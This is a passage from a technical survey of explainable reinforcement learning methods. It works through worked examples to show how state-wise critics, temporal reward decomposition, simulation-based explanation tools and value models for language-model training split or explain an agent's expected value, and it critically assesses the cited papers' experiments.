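Deep Q-learning usually takes the value of the next state from an older copy of the network being trained. Here that would give wrong values, because a network trained on only one type of transition would value the next state as if that type always followed. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely at every step, forever, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a discount of 0.9. The agent's critic correctly outputs 5. If the good-weather and bad-weather critics each learned from their own copies, the first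 would output 10, the value of permanent good weather, and the second would output 0. With the agent's critic as the target, they output 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the values of one good or bad step followed by the usual mixture. Both pairs average 5, so the mistake wouldn't show up in the total.

Once the state-wise critics have converged, one can multiply each by the probability pₖ of its type and add them up:

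Σₖ pₖ Qₖ(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ] = Q̂(s, a) − e(s, a)

The middle expression is the critic's one-step backup, which is the current reward plus the critic's discounted value for the next state. It differs from the critic's output by the Bellman residual e, so the parts add up to that output only where the residual is zero.

In the example where the agent's critic valued the key at 10.8, the door at 12 and the vault at 10, the state-wise critic for reaching the vault would output 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the door, 3 less than the agent's critic. At the key, the state-wise critic for reaching the door would output 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, the same as the agent's critic. Both values are 2.7 too high, because the state-wise critic's output is calculated from the door's value, which is itself too high.

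The key example also shows a limit of the method, which splits a value only by the next step. The agent always goes from the key to the door, so the split has only one part, which equals the whole value. The vault, where all the reward is, doesn't appear. Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest applying the method repeatedly, with assumptions about later transitions. But the number of sequences grows quickly, and four types of transition give 64 sequences over three steps.

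### The power-outage experiment

The test case for the method was a simulated power system with three areas. The agent decides how many power-supply cars to place in each area before an accident. Each car covers 10 megawatts (MW) of damage.

| Area hit | Probability | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 0.2 | 100–200 MW |
| Area 2 | 0.3 | 50–120 MW |
| Area 3 | 0.1 | 50–120 MW |
| All three | 0.4 | 100–150 MW in each |

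The exact amounts of damage can combine in 125,240 ways, but four state-wise critics, one for each row, cover them all. Tsuchiya and colleagues compared the agent's preferred allocation with two that a user might suggest:

| Cars in areas 1, 2 and 3 | Agent's critic | Average of state-wise critics |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 (agent's choice) | 1.3614 | 1.4098 |
| 20, 15, 10 | 1.3610 | 1.3890 |
| 20, 10, 15 | 1.2453 | 1.3562 |

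They first checked whether each state-wise value made sense. Fifteen cars in every area can cover any accident except the larger ones in area 1. The state-wise critic for area 1 gave this allocation a low value and gave higher values to the two allocations with 20 cars in area 1. If all amounts of damage in the range are equally likely, 15 cars earn an average immediate reward of about 0.375 when area 1 is hit, whereas 20 cars always earn 1. This check compares the explanation with the real environment, mostly over a single step.

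In their second check, the state-wise critics ranked the allocations in the same order as the agent's critic. But this is a weak test of consistency, because the sizes of the differences don't match. The agent's critic values the agent's choice only 0.0004 above the second allocation, while the state-wise average puts the difference at 0.0208, about fifty times as much. For the third allocation, the difference shrinks from 0.1161 to 0.0536. A user who asked why the agent rejected the second allocation would get an account of trade-offs between areas, even though the agent's critic gave the two allocations almost equal values.

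Tsuchiya and colleagues took the 3.5% discrepancy for the agent's choice as a sign that the state-wise critics had converged well enough. Some of it could be a Bellman residual that more training would not remove. The weights used in the average could also contribute. The identity requires a probability-weighted average, but the researchers call the combined figure an average without giving the weights. Suppose a door leads to a vault worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a storeroom worth 2 with probability 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, the parts are 9 and 1.8. Their weighted average is 8.28, which is correct, while their plain average is 5.4.

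In this experiment the state-wise critics learned alongside the agent, over 1,500 episodes of three steps each, although the method can also run after training. This let the researchers see that the agent had not yet settled on equal allocation after 500 episodes because it still gave that allocation a very low value for accidents in area 1. They attributed later fluctuations to rare accidents, but one of the two types that fluctuated most, an accident in all three areas, was the most common type. Adding the four critics raised the training time from 19.5 to 107.1 seconds. The researchers left efficient training of the critics after the agent has finished learning for future work.

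### Retraining an agent to predict each reward

Towers and colleagues split the value by time. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, produced the lists that distinguished the drone's late treasure from its series of coins. The network has one output for each of the next N rewards and a last output for everything after that. With N = 2 and a discount of 0.9, the correct outputs for the chain of key, door and vault are:

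| State | Reward now | Reward one step later | All later rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Door | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Vault | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After a step from s to s′, the program finds the action in s′ whose outputs have the highest sum. It then uses that action's outputs to set a separate target for each output in s:

- The first output moves towards the reward just received.
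- Each output in between moves towards the discounted output one place earlier in the list for s′.
- The last output moves towards the discounted sum of the last two outputs for s′.

The key's last output is therefore 0.9 × (9 + 0) = 8.1.

Towers and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which trains only the sum of the outputs with the ordinary Q-learning loss. It did not recover the separate rewards. Any list with the right sum satisfies that loss, and the loss pushes every output in the same direction by the same amount. If the key's three outputs were table entries that started at zero, they would all end at 2.7, although the first two rewards are zero. Their total would still be correct, at 8.1. The experiment confirms an implication of the algebra of occupancy tables, that matching the critic's total does not determine the parts.

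The method can also group rewards, because an agent that plans hundreds of steps ahead would otherwise need hundreds of outputs. When the rewards are grouped in pairs, the drone's list for flying up becomes 0, 0, 3.26, and its list for flying down becomes 0.95, 1.76, 0.81.

The researchers applied the method to DQN agents that other people had already trained to play Atari games. They did not attach new outputs to the finished networks. Instead, they trained a student network for each game, first on the original agent's replay buffer and then for 4 million steps in the game itself. An extra term in the loss penalised the student for departing from the original agent's choices of action. With N = 25, the final scores in one training run were:

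| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The scores show that an agent can have the new outputs without playing worse, but they are poor evidence that the student explains the original agent. The student scored 13% higher than the original at Ms. Pac-Man, so it probably plays differently, and even identical scores could come from different play. The students also ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274.

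Towers and colleagues compared the critics directly by plotting the mean squared difference between the students' Q-values and the originals', averaged over the three games and three repeats. They report that all settings came close to the original Q-values and that predicting each reward separately, rather than in groups, helped. They give the difference only as a curve. Even a difference of zero would show only that the student's predictions add up to the original Q-values, because the original network has no separate predictions to compare with them.

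The method therefore explains the retrained network. The student learns from the rewards in the data and from its own predictions, while the original agent supplies stored experience and preferences between actions. Suppose the original critic overvalued every action in some state by 5. The error wouldn't change its preferences, so the student could copy them and still learn the correct values. An engineer looking for the source of the error would then be examining a network that doesn't have it.

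To produce the explanations, the researchers used students that predicted the next 40 rewards. In one Space Invaders scene, the student predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, and in one Breakout scene every 15. DQN limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so in these games an expected reward can be read as a probability. In Space Invaders, the student gave the first two rewards high probabilities and spread the third and fourth over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing instead of waiting led to an early gain in predicted reward followed by an equal loss, which suggests that an agent that waits will fire a moment later. The researchers judged these patterns using their knowledge of the games, for example that a player can shoot aliens only at intervals. Comparing the 40 predictions with the rewards the student then collected would have tested their accuracy.

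### Probabilities of events at each future step

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, by Ruggeri and colleagues, requires less of the agent. Its method leaves the trained policy unchanged and learns the probability that a chosen event will happen at each future step up to a fixed horizon. The prediction for h steps ahead is trained towards the next state's prediction for h − 1 steps ahead. No prediction is its own target, so errors can't feed back into the predictions they came from, as they can in ordinary bootstrapping. The method can start from any action, including one the policy would not choose, which allows contrastive explanations.

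These predictions separate how likely an event is from how soon it will happen. When the door leads to the vault with probability 0.9 and to the storeroom with probability 0.1, the occupancy of the vault from the key is 0.729. The new method instead gives the vault a probability of 0 for the first two steps and 0.9 for the third. Discounting these probabilities and multiplying them by the rewards gives the key's real value of 7.452. The predictions would not explain why the critic trained on ten unrepresentative episodes valued the key at 4.86, because they are made without using the critic.

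Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method in a taxi task with limited fuel, comparing its explanations with the real future in the true environment rather than with the critic's values. They report that the explanations were accurate and made it easier to adjust the reward function to what people wanted. In a test like this, a low average error would show only that typical predictions are good, because most events are almost impossible at most steps and therefore easy to predict. The error could still be large in the unusual state that an engineer may be examining to understand one strange decision.

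### Running the trained policy in a simulator

Simulation avoids fitting a model. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose simulation in *TalkToAgent* over the two methods that split by time because it doesn't require retraining the agent. Their system answers questions in ordinary language about an agent that controls the pumps of four connected water tanks. A language model picks a suitable explanation tool. If the user asks what the agent expects to happen, another language model rewrites the reward function to return its components separately, such as the penalty for a wrong water level in each of the two lower tanks. The system then runs the policy forward and records each component at each step.

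In one case, the explanation showed that the agent first corrected the level in one lower tank and then improved both together. Kim and colleagues judged such explanations qualitatively. Their main quantitative result covers only the choice of tool. On 90 test questions, the system chose the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% of the time without them.

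They describe the result as a decomposition of the agent's Q-value, which is correct if "Q-value" means the policy's true expected return. But the method needs only the actor and a simulator, so it can't explain a critic whose estimate differs from that return. It decomposes the Mr term of the residual identity and omits the Me term.

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) introduces SPOT, a method that builds a tree of possible futures. SPOT draws 100 actions from the policy in the current state, simulates one next state for each distinct action, and repeats this from every new state. Each node can show the reward, the critic's value and the advantage. Gozlan and Goldman estimate the advantage by the one-step TD error, r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s). Averaged over the policy's actions and the possible next states, this error is the Bellman residual with its sign reversed. The tree could therefore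 show where the critic's value for a state is inconsistent with the reward and its values for the next states, though Gozlan and Goldman use it to advise a human operator.

Gozlan and Goldman's case study is an agent that controls the traffic lights at one junction. They blocked a lane beyond the range of the sensors, so the agent couldn't detect the queue. Two decisions later, SPOT recommended overriding the agent, and 50 decisions after that, it recommended trusting the agent. Each tree was three decisions deep, or 15 seconds of traffic. They contrast SPOT with SHAP, a popular method that divides credit for a decision among the features of the current observation and so couldn't detect the blockage.

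The comparison shows why one might look ahead, but also how much a simulated future can differ from what an agent expects. The blocked lane affected the simulated traffic but was not in the critic's input, so the critic could not have taken it into account. Gozlan and Goldman prove that the most frequently sampled action will match the policy's most probable action, given a large enough sample. This guarantee concerns the policy, and they report no test of how the critic computes its values. They plan user studies to find out whether the advice helps operators.

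With a simulator or a table of occupancies, one can also split a policy's value at a single state. Lee's *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* separates the reward an agent collects before visiting a state from the reward it collects afterwards. A state counts as important if switching to a baseline policy there would greatly change the later reward. In the original chain, all of the key's value of 8.1 comes after the door, so the door would be important if the baseline policy turned back there. This method too describes what policies achieve, regardless of what a critic predicts.

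### What the survey of the field counts

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Among methods that explain single actions, 54 works identify the important features of the current state and 31 describe the outcomes the agent expects. Saulières sorts the second group by what the user sees:

| What the explanation shows | Works |
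|---|---|
| Future states or their features | 16 |
| Future rewards | 10 |
| Sequences of states and actions | 5 |
| Future actions | 1 |

The rows add up to 32 because some works appear in more than one row. The first row includes state-wise critics, the second includes temporal reward decomposition and the reward decomposition of Juozapaitis and colleagues, and the third includes belief maps.

This arrangement helps a reader find a method that produces a particular kind of picture, but it doesn't separate methods by what they are faithful to. For example, the second row contains both agents built to choose actions by the sum of their separate Q-values and students retrained to imitate an existing agent. An explanation of expected rewards relates differently to the critic in each case.

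*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) divides both the expected return and the uncertainty about it among the features an agent currently observes, and tests the results in tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper. The method can identify the squares on the present board that make an agent unsure of winning, but it does not list the future positions the agent expects.

### Value models for training language models

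Critics also help to train language models, where they are often called value models. The language model is the actor, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the text so far. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that when a learned reward model scores the response, the reward comes at the last token, every earlier reward is zero, and the discount is 1. The critic still gives a value at every token.

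In this setting, a text only grows, so no state can occur twice in one response. Without discounting, a state's occupancy is therefore the probability of reaching it. A critic's value for a partial response should equal the sum, over all possible complete responses, of each one's probability multiplied by its score.

Because all the reward arrives at the end, splitting the value by time would show only when the response was likely to finish. Splitting it by kind of reward would reveal slightly more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic's prediction usually includes penalties for moving too far from a reference model, so one could separate the expected score from the expected penalties.

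Splitting the value by type of complete response would probably be most informative. Suppose correct answers to a mathematics problem score 1 and others score 0, and the critic gives a partial solution a value of 0.6. The model might use an algebraic method that succeeds 90% of the time in half its continuations and a guess that succeeds 30% of the time in the other half, contributing 0.45 and 0.15 to the value. Or it might always use one method that succeeds 60% of the time. Sampling many continuations and sorting them by method would show which of these the model actually does. It would not show which continuations the critic learned the 0.6 from, because the language model was changing while the critic trained.

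In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the critic is a language model that reasons in writing before it rates the likelihood of success with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts into a value between 0 and 1. The written reasoning may mention likely mistakes or outcomes, which makes it easier to understand than a bare number. But the format doesn't require the critic to assign probabilities to those outcomes or make them add up to the score. An engineer could test whether the reasoning affects the score by editing a predicted outcome in the text and having the critic score the response again.

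*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) instead estimates the value from the language model's own internal states. For comparison, it trains a separate critic that starts from the same pretrained network as the language model, and gives each estimator 4,096 training examples. Both estimators produce a single number for the expected reward, so interpreting the first estimator's number means interpreting the language model itself rather than a separate critic.

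*The Value Axis* (2026) also examines the language model's internal activity without training a critic. It uses 300 artificial conversations in which a model has to infer a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The paper subtracts the model's average internal activity before it finds the rule from the average afterwards, which gives a direction that tracks how well the model is doing. Position along this direction is again a single number, and it doesn't separate the possible futures that might make the model's prospects good or bad.

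A study of the reward model comes closer to a decomposition. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a response's high reward using the examples that trained the reward model. Each example is a pair of responses, one of which people preferred. The method looks for a weighted average of the differences between preferred and rejected responses that reproduces the features of the high-reward response. It therefore traces the reward to the reward model's training data, not the critic's. The paper acknowledges that several weighted averages may fit equally well, so here too even a perfect match does not show which training examples produced the reward.
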